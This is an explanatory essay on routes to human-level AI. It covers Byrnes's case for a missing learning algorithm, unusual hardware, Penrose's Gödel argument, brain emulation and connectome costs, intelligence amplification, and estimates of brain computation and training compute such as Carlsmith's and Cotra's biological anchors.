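None of these proposals shows that a much better learning method exists. The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes (2025), in *Foom & Doom 1*, argues that one must exist, because people already use an algorithm that can carry out very large projects. Humans have founded companies and gone to the moon without a more intelligent species to assign the tasks and keep the project on track. LLMs, he says, still need people to do that on projects of this size.

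Byrnes locates most of that algorithm in the cortex, the folded outer part of the brain. The cortex has about 100 million repeating units, each with roughly six layers that differ in their types of neuron and patterns of connection. He thinks the whole cortex runs a more or less uniform learning algorithm that starts from random settings and works with a few other structures. On this view, much the same machinery learns language, vision and engineering, and evolution did not build separate machinery for each.

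The genome limits how complicated the algorithm can be. Human DNA has about three billion base pairs. Each can be one of four kinds and so holds two bits, for a total of about 750 megabytes. The brain has roughly 10¹⁴ connections, so even if the whole genome described only the brain, it would have less than one bit for every 16,000 connections. The genome therefore cannot specify what an adult knows and must instead encode a way of growing and learning. Byrnes adds that not much evolution separates us from chimpanzees.

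His last step is about generality. People invented farming, science, computers and rockets with the same brain design, though none of these has a straightforward connection to life on the African savannah. A person can also learn to operate an unfamiliar remote-controlled robot with a few hours' practice. Engineers adapt today's AI to each new field, and many people expect future AI to take over this work. Byrnes expects the right AI to need no such development project, because it would learn a new field as a person does.

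Neuroscientists have dozens of conflicting theories of how the cortex works. Byrnes argues that a correct and complete theory would let someone build a simulation that could do what the cortex does, and that existing simulations are toys. He concludes that a "simple(ish) core of intelligence" is still undiscovered, and that LLM developers are making up for its absence with enormous amounts of computation and engineering. He guesses that a single gaming chip would be enough to run a human-level mind once someone discovers this core.

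He thinks LLMs lack the core because their power comes almost entirely from imitating human text. Deaf children in Nicaragua who had no grammatical language to copy created one, which an LLM trained on text without grammar would not do. Part of this difference is due to what the children were trying to do. In 2017 Igor Mordatch and Pieter Abbeel gave simple neural networks a shared task in a simulated world, and the networks developed a small code that combined symbols for actions and places. The code was nothing like a human language, but it suggests that LLMs don't invent language partly because their task is to predict text, which developers can change, and not only because of the networks themselves.

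Byrnes makes a strong case that human-level intelligence does not require the trillions of words that LLMs are trained on. He also says he believes that an LLM cannot reach the same level by a less efficient route, but that he will not argue for this in the essay.

The genome argument is also weaker than it looks. A 750-megabyte program could contain a great many separate tricks, and brains are not the only systems with a compact learning algorithm. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, replying to Byrnes, wrote that a 30-page guide could convey much of how modern LLMs work, although it took many years of research to get there. An LLM's parameters, like an adult brain, mostly hold what it has learned. As for rockets, modern humans lived for well over 100,000 years before anyone farmed, and getting from farming to rocketry then took billions of people passing on what they learned. Byrnes's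 point is that nobody outside the species taught them, but much of the ability lies in the accumulated culture rather than in any one brain's algorithm.

### Would somebody have found it already?

One reply to Byrnes is that researchers have already found most of the missing idea. A commenter on his essay quoted the neuroscientist Beren Millidge, who wrote that machine-learning models have "basically cracked many of the secrets of the cortex". In support, the commenter noted that several quite different network designs, including Mamba, perform about as well as transformers but not substantially better. If design details hardly matter, the main principles may already be known, and most further gains may come from scale. Another commenter replied that the designs could equally have hit the same limit because they share a mistake. The comparison can't rule this out, because all of them learn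 mainly by predicting text.

Another commenter, who had modelled the basal ganglia, a deeper part of the brain, thought the cortex and transformers do roughly the same job of building a large predictive model of the world. On that view, LLMs mainly lack equivalents of the brain's other parts, and human-level AI would be an LLM with important additions. Byrnes answers that researchers already know about those other parts and use them where they help. If he is wrong about the cortex, his argument comes close to Hassabis's position.

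Greenblatt's main objection is that weak versions of a technology usually come before good ones. Someone would build an inefficient form of the new method and run it on a very large cluster, perhaps combined with an LLM, long before anyone could run the efficient form on a gaming chip. A commenter expects this of the brain's method in particular, because evolution works in small steps that each have to be useful. The algorithm is therefore probably a collection of improvements (the commenter suggests twenty as an example), and partial copies of it should already be useful. Thousands of researchers are looking, so the absence of any impressive partial copy is some evidence against a vastly better method that is nearly within reach.

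The evidence is not very strong, though. One of the steps might account for most of the benefit. And people who copy a machine part by part do not follow the order in which its inventors built it. A copied steam engine may not run until the last piece is in place.

Byrnes concedes that profitable technologies seldom go undiscovered for years after they become possible. He offers a few exceptions, such as wheels on suitcases and Bitcoin, and points out that the Riemann Hypothesis, a famous problem in mathematics, remains unsolved despite a long-standing million-dollar prize, though its solution might be short. Suitcase wheels are a poor comparison, since nobody was spending billions of dollars a year on the problem. The mathematical example is better, because a short idea can be hard to find even when many people want it. It shows that a simple core could have escaped notice, but not that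 one has. Greenblatt himself said he could easily change his mind, and put the chance that LLMs would be the key method at about 65% if AGI arrives before 2035, which leaves a substantial chance that something else would be.

### What researchers think

The best-known survey on this question was done for *Future of AI Research*, a report by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a scientific society (AAAI, 2025). Of the 475 respondents, about 20% were students, 67% worked mainly in academia, and 19% were in corporate research. Just over half were in North America. 76% thought that "scaling up current AI approaches" to yield AGI was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to succeed.

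News coverage narrowed the question. The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* put language models in the headline, and TechSpot's *Most AI experts say chasing AGI with more compute is a losing strategy* described the question as being about adding computing power and data to current models. The phrase "current AI approaches" covers more than LLMs, and it doesn't specify how much an approach must change before it stops being current.

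The 76% may not be a share of all 475 respondents either, because people chose which topics to answer. A little over 55% answered the questions on reasoning, and 31% answered those on AI with a physical body. If the share who answered the AGI questions was in that range, the 76% is a share of roughly 150 to 260 people, who may differ from those who skipped the questions. AAAI warned of this bias in its results on physical AI. Academics also see less of the leading laboratories' unreleased work, although they have less money at stake than Brockman or Altman.

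The respondents' views on symbols are harder to interpret. Of those who estimated the minimum share of symbolic techniques needed for human-level reasoning, 61.8% put it at half or more. It is unclear what half would mean for an LLM that writes a program and then runs it, so the result may support Marcus less than it appears to.

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley who sat on the AAAI panel, complained that companies had made vast investments in scaling without comparable efforts to understand what was going on. Someone could agree with him and still expect scaling to succeed.

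The panel worked between summer 2024 and spring 2025. Since then, companies have come to rely much more on reinforcement learning, and the systems have improved a great deal. This is evidence against the view that progress would stall, but the survey did not ask whether it would. The 2026 statement from DeepMind suggests that doubts about existing methods remain common even among people who build on them. If a laboratory adds continual learning to a transformer next year and gets human-level AI, many of the 76% will say they were right that scaling was not enough, and people who favoured scaling will also say they were right.

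## The view that a different machine or an altered mind must come first

Byrnes thinks a gaming chip could run a human-level mind once somebody finds the right algorithm. Other people expect a new kind of machine or a better human mind to come first. Some make a claim of necessity, that conventional processors cannot do the work or that unaided researchers will never find out how to make them do it. Others make a weaker claim of priority, that another route will get there sooner. Supporting a necessity claim requires showing that chips or people have a limit, while a priority claim depends only on costs and dates. Most people who build unusual hardware make priority claims, and so do most supporters of brain emulation. The main exception is Penrose, who makes a necessity claim.

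### Unusual hardware

A conventional chip stores numbers in memory and moves them to the circuits that do the arithmetic. In a large neural network, moving the numbers can take more time and energy than multiplying them. Neuromorphic chips imitate the brain by putting a little memory beside each of many small processors. Their artificial neurons communicate in brief pulses called spikes, and do almost nothing until a spike arrives. If 2% of the neurons are active, the chip does work only for those, while a graphics chip would normally calculate an output for every neuron.

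Intel's Hala Point, a neuromorphic system from 2024, has 1.15 billion artificial neurons and draws up to 2,600 watts. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons and runs on roughly 20 watts, so it uses about a ten-thousandth as much power per neuron, and its neurons are far more complicated. Engineers therefore have a lot of room to improve efficiency, which is their goal, but a graphics chip can calculate all the same spikes given enough electricity.

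Analog chips save energy by letting physics do the arithmetic. The current through a resistor equals its conductance times the voltage, and currents that flow into the same wire add up. A grid of resistors therefore computes

Iᵢ = Σⱼ Gᵢⱼ Vⱼ

where the Vⱼ are input voltages, the Gᵢⱼ are conductances and the Iᵢ are output currents. Most of a neural network's running time goes on sums of exactly this kind, with the network's parameters in place of the conductances. A grid of 1,000 by 1,000 resistors does a million multiplications at once, and none of the parameters has to move.

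In theory, a machine that used every digit of a continuous quantity could compute things that no digital machine can. In practice, noise hides all but the first few digits, and a digital chip can store more digits than that. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, also pointed out in 2022 that each analog device has its own small flaws, and a network that has learned to work with one device's flaws may fail on another. Moravec and Solomonoff expected makers to educate one machine and copy the result into all the others, but that would no longer be possible with such devices.

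Quantum computers are a more radical departure from conventional processors. Describing the state of n quantum bits takes 2ⁿ numbers, which is about 10¹⁵ for 50 bits. But reading the machine yields only n ordinary bits, so a programmer has to make the wrong answers cancel out during the calculation. Researchers know how to get a huge gain in speed this way for a few kinds of problem, such as factoring large numbers and simulating molecules. The gain is smaller for searching through N possibilities, which takes about √N steps instead of about N. Searching a trillion possibilities would take around a million steps, although each step is much slower than a step on a graphics chip. Nobody has shown a large practical gain for training a network on ordinary text. A conventional computer can calculate anything a quantum computer can, given enough time and memory, so human-level AI would require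 a quantum machine only if conventional chips would take impossibly long.

All three kinds of hardware must also compete with chips that keep improving, so a new machine could still win, but not with a modest advantage. Suppose a new device starts with a tenfold advantage in cost per operation and takes three years to reach the market. If conventional chips improve by a factor of 1.5 each year, as Genewein and colleagues estimate, the advantage falls to about threefold. Better software reduces it further, unless that software also runs on the new device. Genewein and colleagues calculate that hardware and software improvements together could cut the computing cost of an AI job from a billion dollars to about a thousand in ten years.

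### The hardware lottery

The choice of chips can also affect which ideas researchers pursue. In *The Hardware Lottery* (2020), the computer scientist Sara Hooker, then at Google, argued that an idea sometimes wins because it suits the available hardware and software, even if other ideas are better.

Neural networks are Hooker's main example. By the end of the 1980s researchers had backpropagation, the standard method of working out how to adjust each parameter, and networks that could recognise images. But the processors of the time were best at doing one calculation after another, while a neural network needs enormous numbers of multiplications that can be done at the same time. Graphics chips, designed for video games, turned out to be good at this. Hooker notes that in 2012 Google researchers used 16,000 processor cores for a network that learned to detect cats, and that a year later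 another team did the task with two cores and four graphics chips.

The transformer also happened to suit the available hardware. Unlike an LSTM, it can process every word of a training text at once, which makes good use of a graphics chip. Sparse networks fit these chips less well. A network in which 90% of the connections are zero needs only a tenth of the multiplications, but graphics chips handle numbers in solid blocks, so skipping scattered zeros often saves little time. Someone who tries the idea may see almost no benefit and drop it. Designing a chip for sparse networks would cost tens of millions of dollars and take years, and few companies will pay for that before there is evidence that the idea works.

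Hooker's argument makes it hard to tell a missing idea from a missing machine, since the important idea could already be published and look bad on current chips. It does not show that such an idea exists. Conventional chips can run even ideas that suit them badly, so a big advantage ought to show up in small experiments. This reply isn't conclusive, because testing a model a thousandth the size of GPT-3 would have taught researchers little about GPT-3's ability to pick up tasks from a few examples, and some other method might also look unimpressive until somebody runs it on a large scale.

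### Could a brain do what no chip can?

Penrose claims that human-level AI is impossible without a different kind of machine. In *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and *Shadows of the Mind* (1994), he argued that human mathematicians understand things that no computation can establish. He started from a theorem that the logician Kurt Gödel published in 1931. Let F be a formal system, which is a set of axioms and rules so exact that a computer could check every proof. If F covers basic arithmetic, there is a sentence G that amounts to "F cannot prove G". If F proved G, then G would be false and F would contradict itself. So if F is consistent (never contradicts itself), it cannot prove G, and G is true.

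Penrose's argument then goes roughly as follows:

1. Suppose some program F captures everything that mathematicians can establish about arithmetic.
2. Mathematicians can see that their own methods are reliable, so they know that F is consistent.
3. They therefore know that G is true.
4. F cannot prove G, so F does not capture everything they can establish.

If this argument works, no program can do all that a mathematician does. But step 2 is doubtful. Mathematicians are fallible, and even principles that seem obvious to an expert can be inconsistent. Gottlob Frege built arithmetic on such principles, and in 1902 Bertrand Russell found a contradiction in them. If a brain does run some program F, nobody has read it, and it might be too long for anyone to tell whether it is consistent. A mathematician can prove only that if F is consistent, then G is true, and F can prove that too.

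Penrose replied that mathematicians can find and correct their errors, and that his argument concerns what they can establish after doing so. But an AI only has to match real mathematicians. A program that makes mistakes and usually corrects them would be good enough, and Gödel's theorem does not rule out such a program.

Penrose also needed a physical process in the brain that no computer could imitate. Standard quantum mechanics does not provide one, because a conventional computer can simulate it, however slowly. He therefore proposed new physics, in which gravity ends a superposition (a combination of several quantum states) in a way that no computer could calculate. The anaesthetist Stuart Hameroff suggested that this happens in microtubules, tiny protein tubes inside neurons and other cells.

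Heat and collisions destroy superpositions, a process called decoherence. In 2000 the physicist Max Tegmark calculated that a superposition in a microtubule would last about 10⁻¹³ seconds. A neuron takes about a thousandth of a second to fire, which is ten billion times as long. Hameroff and two colleagues disputed Tegmark's assumptions and calculated 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ seconds, or longer if the surrounding material shields the microtubules. Even if they are right, a long-lasting superposition would show only that the brain might be a quantum computer, not that it does anything uncomputable.

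In a 2024 study of microtubules and consciousness, researchers at Wellesley College reported that rats given a drug that binds to microtubules took about a minute longer to pass out under an anaesthetic. This suggests that microtubules have some role in anaesthesia, but it provides very little evidence about whether a chip could do a rat's thinking, and even less about a mathematician's.

A newer argument that minds depend on their material is also mainly about consciousness. In 2025 the neuroscientists Borjan Milinkovic and Jaan Aru proposed "biological computationalism". They argue that brains combine separate spikes with continuous electrical and chemical changes, that processes in molecules, cells and whole networks all affect one another, and that the need to save energy shapes all of this. On their account, there is no program that could be separated from the tissue and run elsewhere,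 and a conscious machine might need a new kind of physical system. They may be right about consciousness, but an AI can do a person's work by a different method, as chess programs already do without reproducing a grandmaster's brain chemistry.

Recent results in mathematics make the necessity claim harder to defend, because Penrose thought computers would lack mathematical insight. Genewein and colleagues' list of results from 2026 includes an OpenAI proof about a version of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, and a proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture about quantum speed-ups. The second proof is in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Not all the results on the list have been checked this way, and some may contain errors.

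A Lean proof can't strictly refute Penrose, because it is a proof inside a formal system and he never denied that computers could find those. But nearly all published mathematics would also fit inside such a system, so if people do have an ability that chips lack, they hardly seem to need it for that work. Success in mathematics does not prove that conventional chips can do every other kind of intellectual work, but it does mean that anyone who thinks they can't should be able to name a task they can't do and explain why.

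### Copying a brain

Whole brain emulation appeals to people who doubt that anyone will soon find the principles of intelligence, because it would copy a system that already works. Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Whole Brain Emulation*, argued that researchers would not have to understand the whole brain. They would need a complete record of its parts and connections, and rules for how each part responds from moment to moment. The roadmap has three stages:

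- **Scan.** Technicians preserve a brain, cut it into very thin slices and photograph them under microscopes.
- **Interpret.** Software traces each neuron from slice to slice, finds the synapses (the junctions where neurons pass signals) and estimates how strong they are.
- **Simulate.** A computer calculates how all the neurons affect one another, and connects them to a simulated body and surroundings.

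The difficulty of emulating a brain depends on how much detail the emulation must include. Sandberg and Bostrom use a scale from level 1, which represents only broad functions, to level 11, which includes quantum interactions. Greater detail requires more data and computing power, but less understanding, because programmers don't need to know what each large component does. Most participants at a 2007 workshop in Oxford thought that levels 4 to 6 would be enough. Level 4 represents individual neurons and their spikes, level 5 adds the electrical state of their membranes, and level 6 adds the concentrations of chemicals inside them. The participants thought that emulation at these levels would require images that resolve details of 5 by 5 by 50 nanometres.

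Brain emulation assumes what Sandberg and Bostrom call scale separation, meaning that above some level of detail, smaller events can be ignored. An emulator of an old computer, for example, can reproduce its bits without tracking the electric currents in its circuits. Sandberg and Bostrom acknowledge that emulation is infeasible if the brain has no such level. Milinkovic and Aru's argument therefore counts much more against emulation than against AI in general.

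So far, researchers have complete wiring diagrams, or connectomes, only for small animals. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) gives the figures for the worm, mouse and human samples, and *First complete connectome of male fly central nervous system* (MRC Laboratory of Molecular Biology, 2026) gives the fly's neuron count.

| Animal | Neurons | What researchers have mapped |
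|---|---|---|
| Roundworm | 302 | The whole nervous system, about ten times |
| Fruit fly (male) | 166,700 | The whole brain and nerve cord |
| Mouse | about 70 million | One cubic millimetre, 0.2% of the brain |
| Human | about 86 billion | One cubic millimetre, 0.00007% of the brain |

The mouse sample contains about 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses. According to Superinteressante's *Cientistas revelam o mapa mais detalhado do cérebro de um mamífero*, more than 150 scientists worked on it for seven years. In the human sample, people had fully checked only 104 of roughly 16,000 cells.

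Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that the cost of reconstructing a neuron has fallen from about $16,500 for the first worm to about $100 in recent work on young zebrafish. At $100 per neuron, a mouse brain would cost $7 billion and a human brain $8.6 trillion. The price would have to fall to about one cent per neuron before a human scan cost less than a billion dollars, and mammalian neurons are larger and harder to trace than those of a fish. The male fly took the equivalent of 44 years of human work, and at the same rate per neuron a human brain would take about 23 million years, so software will have to do nearly all the checking.

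The images of a human brain would fill 2 to 2.8 billion terabytes. The best compression that Zanichelli and colleagues mention, 128-fold, would still leave around 20 million terabytes.

Emulation mainly lacks data, and running an emulation may be easier than making the scan. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that emulating a mouse brain would take about 10¹⁴ FLOP per second, which a single modern graphics chip can deliver. But the model would need one to two terabytes of memory, and the chip they use for comparison has 0.288 terabytes. Several chips could hold the model, though they would have to exchange data quickly.

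Even a perfect wiring diagram leaves out much of that data. Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, explains that a connectome gives the number of synapses between two neurons, but not how strong each synapse is, how long a signal takes to cross it, or the electrical properties of the cells. In 2024 Philip Shiu and colleagues tried filling the gaps in the fly with the simplest possible assumptions. In outline, the voltage Vᵢ of each neuron follows

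τ dVᵢ/dt = −(Vᵢ − V₀) + w Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ sⱼ

Here Aᵢⱼ is the number of synapses from neuron j to neuron i, with a minus sign if they are inhibitory, and sⱼ represents the spikes from neuron j. Without input, Vᵢ drifts back to its resting value V₀ over a time set by τ. When Vᵢ reaches a threshold, the neuron fires and Vᵢ resets. Every neuron has the same properties, and the researchers adjusted just one number, w, for the whole brain. The model still correctly predicted how several circuits for feeding and grooming respond. This is strong evidence that wiring matters a lot in flies, although Mineault notes that mammals rely more on learning.

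In March 2026 the company Eon Systems claimed to have connected a model of this kind to a virtual fly body and produced several behaviours. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* reports that Eon plans to emulate a mouse within two years. That schedule looks very optimistic, because researchers have mapped only 0.2% of a mouse brain. Eon's scan also did not include the fly's body. The simulated synapses do not change with experience, so the fly cannot form long-term memories, as Cuarto Poder's *Un experimento revolucionario* points out. A human emulation with that limitation could not learn a new job.

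Lifelike movement is a poor test of an emulation. In *The digital sphinx*, Tuthill (2026) describes how he and three colleagues connected the wiring of a roundworm, which has no legs, to a simulated fly. They trained an artificial network to translate the worm's signals into leg movements, and the fly walked realistically even though the wiring had nothing to do with flies. A convincing emulation would have to reproduce what happens inside the brain, including how it responds when someone interferes with particular neurons. But no one has yet recorded more than 90% of any animal's neurons at once precisely enough to detect individual spikes.

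Few people would say that human-level AI has to wait for brain emulation. Bostrom wrote in The Conversation that emulation would take very sophisticated technology but no deep theoretical breakthrough, and that nobody knows which route will reach human-level AI first. He also expected that before emulation worked even crudely, what researchers had learned about the brain would help them build AI that borrows from it without copying it. If so, emulation research might provide the missing idea, and others might use it to reach human-level AI first. Zanichelli and colleagues think that fewer than 500 people in the world work directly on emulation.

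### Smarter researchers

Intelligence amplification, the improvement of human thought through technology or biology, could lead to AI indirectly if enhanced people found the idea that everyone else had missed. In his 2010 talk, Vinge described the novelist David Brin's view of computers as an extra layer of the brain, which would supply processing power while the living part supplied desires and goals.

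Present brain interfaces are a long way from this. In 2023 a team at Stanford read signals from the brain of a woman who could no longer speak intelligibly and turned them into text at 62 words a minute. This helped her greatly, but ordinary conversation runs at about 160 words a minute, and an interface slower than speech adds nothing for a healthy researcher. It would have to give people new abilities, such as a much larger working memory, and nobody has shown how to do that.

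The gains from genetic enhancement are easier to estimate. In 2014, Shulman and Bostrom calculated how much IQ could be gained by choosing, from several embryos, the one with the best genetic prospects for intelligence. They assumed that genetic differences among embryos from the same parents have a standard deviation of 7.5 IQ points. The best of ten embryos would on average be 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, or about 11.5 points. If a whole generation gained that much, nearly ten times as many people in it would score above 145, which could matter a lot for research.

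However, the calculation assumes perfect prediction. Ehud Karavani and colleagues estimated in 2019 that choosing among ten embryos with the genetic predictors of the time would raise IQ by only about 2.5 points. Selecting over several generations of cells in a laboratory might give much larger gains, but that technique does not yet exist for humans.

Enhancement would speed up AI research if it came in time, and Bostrom expects smarter people to make faster progress in computer science. But there is little sign so far that the missing idea is beyond unenhanced people, who invented the transformer and then found ways to train models to reason. AI can also amplify their abilities without surgery. Genewein and colleagues mention a recent project that used AI to translate a 500,000-line program into another programming language in under two weeks. A team of programmers could have done the same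 job given much longer, so the example is better evidence that AI can save researchers time than that it can lead them to ideas they would never have had alone.

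## How much computation human-level thought needs

If existing machines can do as many operations per second as human-level thought needs, something other than a shortage of processing power must be holding back human-level AI, perhaps a missing idea or the lack of the right kind of training. If thought needs far more than today's machines can deliver, the case for waiting for more chips, or for a different kind of machine, is much stronger. Nobody can measure the requirement directly, so the usual approach is to look at the brain and estimate how fast a digital computer would have to be to do the same job.

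### Counting signals

In 1998 Bostrom multiplied four numbers:

10¹¹ neurons × 5,000 synapses each × 100 signals a second × 5 bits a signal = 2.5 × 10¹⁷

He rounded this to 10¹⁷ operations per second, counting each bit as one operation. He thought the true figure could not be much higher but might be much lower. Large groups of neurons often have to fire together to make a signal stand out from the noise, and a computer would not need to repeat the signal so many times.

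The firing rate Bostrom used now looks far too high. The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith, who consulted more than 30 experts on the question for Open Philanthropy, used an average of 0.1 to 1 spikes a second in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020). Using that rate lowers the result of Bostrom's multiplication by a factor of 100 to 1,000, to between 2.5 × 10¹⁴ and 2.5 × 10¹⁵.

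Carlsmith's preferred method also starts from the signals between cells. The brain's 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses together receive about 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ spikes per second. In a simple model, each spike takes 1 FLOP, to add the strength of the synapse to the receiving neuron's total. Carlsmith allows up to 100 FLOP in case the real effect is more complicated, and gets a range of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP per second. He gets the same range by allowing between 100 and a million FLOP per second to compute whether each neuron fires.

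The brain also uses slower chemical signals, electric fields and cells other than neurons. Carlsmith doubts that these would add much to the total, because they are mostly slower, less precise or less common than spikes. He is less sure about learning, which changes the synapses, but it may need little extra computation because many of the changes happen slowly.

### Scaling up from one part

Moravec based his estimate on the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, rather than on a count of signals. He took the retina's work to be detecting edges and motion, and estimated that a robot's vision program would need about 10⁹ calculations per second to do the same. Multiplying by roughly 100,000 to allow for the size of the rest of the brain gives 10¹⁴ calculations per second.

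This method has the advantage of measuring the task rather than the cells that perform it. Bostrom thought the result might be too high, because evolution has probably made the retina more efficient than the cortex. In a 2005 postscript, he added that a similar calculation based on the early stages of hearing gave the same result.

Moravec's estimate is weak because the retina does more than he assumed. It can anticipate motion, adapt to different lighting and signal when something expected fails to appear. Carlsmith estimates that neural networks trained to predict the retina's output would need 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ FLOP per second for the whole retina, at least 10,000 times Moravec's figure. Scaling from the retina to the brain adds more uncertainty, because the brain is between 1,000 and a million times as large, depending on whether one compares mass, volume, neurons, synapses or energy use.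 Scaling Moravec's figure gives 10¹² to 10¹⁵ FLOP per second for the brain, and scaling the network figure gives 10¹⁶ to 10²⁰. Carlsmith gives the higher range little weight, since the networks may use more computation than the retina's tasks require.

Carlsmith also tried the method on image recognition. One good program takes about 10⁹ FLOP to classify a picture, and people can recognise about ten pictures a second, so matching that speed would take 10¹⁰ FLOP per second. In his middle case, the task uses between 0.01% and 0.1% of the brain's capacity, and doing it as well as a person would take 100 times the program's computation. That gives 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁶ FLOP per second for the whole brain. Carlsmith admits that he more or less made up these adjustments.

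| Estimate | FLOP per second |
|---|---|
| Bostrom, counting signals | 10¹⁷ |
| Moravec, scaling up the retina | 10¹⁴ |
| Carlsmith, modelling signals between cells | 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ |
| Carlsmith, scaling up networks that imitate the retina | 10¹⁶ to 10²⁰ |
| Carlsmith, scaling up image recognition | 10¹³ to 3 × 10¹⁷ |

Physics suggests an upper limit on the brain's computation. Erasing a bit uses a minimum amount of energy, and ordinary computer arithmetic erases bits, so even an ideal computer running on the brain's 20 watts could do no more than about 7 × 10²¹ ordinary FLOP per second. The brain could in theory exceed this, because a system can compute while erasing very little, but several of the experts were confident that the brain is far below it.

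In the summary *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes to Match the Human Brain*, Carlsmith concludes that 10¹⁵ FLOP per second would more likely than not be enough to do what the brain does, given the right software. He puts the chance of needing more than 10²¹ FLOP per second below 10%. He also warns that the experts he happened to interview may have leaned towards low figures.

The brain shows that some amount of computation is enough for human-level thought, but it doesn't show the minimum. Carlsmith compares the problem to working out how many bricks a bridge needs when you have seen only one bridge. Counting its bricks would give you a sufficient number, but a better engineer might need far fewer.

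A leading AI chip now performs about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second at the low precision that neural networks use, so a data centre with 100,000 of them performs about 10²⁰. That matches or exceeds every estimate in the table, so unless the estimates are badly wrong, existing hardware is already fast enough to run a human-level mind. A simulation also needs enough memory. When the neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich ran a large brain simulation, he could not store all the synapse strengths, which would have taken 10,000 terabytes, so his program had to regenerate the simulated brain's anatomy at every step.

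### Imitating the cells or doing their job

Much of the spread in the estimates comes from uncertainty about how much detail a program must include. Neuroscientists cannot reliably measure how a neuron turns its inputs into outputs in a normally behaving animal, so they don't know which details a simpler model could leave out. At one extreme, giving every neuron its own elaborate neural network could take about 10²¹ FLOP per second.

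A program that does the same job differently might leave out nearly all of this. In a December 2025 note to *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, Byrnes (2023) gives the example of the Super Nintendo, a 1990s games console that ran at about 3 megahertz. A programmer struggled to make a perfect reproduction of it keep up on a 3-gigahertz computer, which is a thousand times as fast. But in the 1990s people played the same games on 25-megahertz computers, using programs that copied the console less exactly.

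Byrnes applies this to the brain. He takes the lower part of Carlsmith's range, with 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ spikes arriving at synapses each second and 1 FLOP for each. He guesses that using the brain's learning method directly, rather than simulating neurons that use it, would reduce the computation by perhaps another factor of 100, but he doesn't justify the number. He concludes that 10¹⁴ FLOP per second is more than enough. An Nvidia RTX 4090, a gaming card on sale in 2023, can do 8.3 × 10¹³ FLOP per second. He is 75% confident that one PC with this card could run an AI as capable as the mathematician John von Neumann, at human speed.

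That 75% assumes that somebody has discovered how to build such an AI and that researchers have then had about three years to make it efficient. When Byrnes wrote, 108 forecasters on the website Metaculus had a median estimate of the computation needed of 3 × 10¹⁷, or 3,000 times his figure, though for a somewhat different test of human-level AI.

The best objection to Byrnes is about memory bandwidth. The card can read about 10¹² bytes a second from its memory. One commenter argued that a model with 10¹⁴ synapses would have to read about 100 times that much each second, and so would need about 100 cards. The commenter added that the real requirement would be nearer 10¹⁷ FLOP per second, because graphics chips handle sparse networks badly.

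Byrnes replies that the brain has far more synapses than useful information. By comparing people with language models, he first estimated that an adult stores at most about 10 gigabytes, which the card could read 100 times a second. In June 2024 he raised the limit to about 100 gigabytes, after a reader reminded him of Kim Peek, who had reportedly memorised thousands of books. Byrnes thinks this makes little difference, but it seems to weaken the claim about a single card more than he allows, because the information would not fit in the card's 24 gigabytes if the true figure is close to 100. It does little to weaken the claim that existing hardware is sufficient, since even a thousand gaming cards would be a small cluster for an AI company.

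### Running and training

The case for more chips rests mainly on the computation needed for training. In Carlsmith's example, an image-recognition network takes about 10¹⁰ FLOP to classify one picture but took about 10¹⁹ FLOP to train, a billion times as much.

A human life gives a rough idea of what training a mind might take. Thirty-two years is about 10⁹ seconds. If the brain does the equivalent of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, the computation that turns a baby into an experienced adult is:

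10¹⁵ FLOP per second × 10⁹ seconds = 10²⁴ FLOP

Outside analysts estimate that the largest AI training runs have used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, or 500 times as much. The resulting systems still cannot do everything a capable adult can.

One explanation is that the training methods are inefficient. A commenter on Byrnes's post compared GPT-3 with only the parts of the cortex that handle language. These might do 10¹³ FLOP per second, or 10²² FLOP over 10⁹ seconds, while training GPT-3 took about 3 × 10²³ FLOP, or about 30 times as much. GPT-3 was also trained on nearly 1,000 times as much language as a person encounters. Some of that extra text may be a sensible trade, because a larger network learns more from each example. That suits a brain, which has only a few decades to learn, while a laboratory has plenty of text and can train a smaller network for longer. But this trade doesn't explain why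 models also need more computation than people.

The estimate of the brain's computation could also be too low. If the brain does 5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per second instead of 10¹⁵, a lifetime comes to 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP and the excess disappears. Carlsmith thinks a figure that high is less likely but does not rule it out.

A third possibility is that the calculation leaves out evolution, which shaped the baby's brain before it learned anything. A network starts with random numbers, so its training may have to produce some of what evolution gave the baby as well as what the baby learns in childhood. If the genome mainly encodes a learning method, as Byrnes argues, evolution may have needed an enormous search to find it. In that case, researchers can either find a comparable method themselves or compensate with more computation.

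The comparison also understates the models' efficiency in one respect, because a leading LLM learns about medicine, law and dozens of languages, and no adult knows all of these. Even so, the excess is evidence that present methods aren't close to the best possible. They may still reach human level if someone pays for the extra computation.

### Biological anchors

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, a colleague of Carlsmith's, used comparisons of this kind to forecast when a company could afford to train transformative AI, meaning AI that would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. This is not quite the same as human-level AI, but it is close enough for the forecast to be relevant. She began by estimating how much compute the training would take with the algorithms of 2020.

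For the first step she used six comparisons with biology, which she called anchors. A 2022 guide to her report by the research organisation Epoch AI gives each anchor's middle estimate and the weight she gave it.

| Anchor | What it assumes training would take | FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | About as much as a brain does from birth to age 32, adjusted upwards | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Short horizon | A brain-sized network that gets feedback within seconds or minutes | 10³² | 15% |
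| Genome | A network with as many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 10³³ | 10% |
| Medium horizon | A brain-sized network that gets feedback within hours or days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Long horizon | A brain-sized network that gets feedback after weeks or years | 10³⁷ | 20% |
| Evolution | As much as all nervous systems did since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |

She kept the remaining 10% for the possibility that all of these were much too low.

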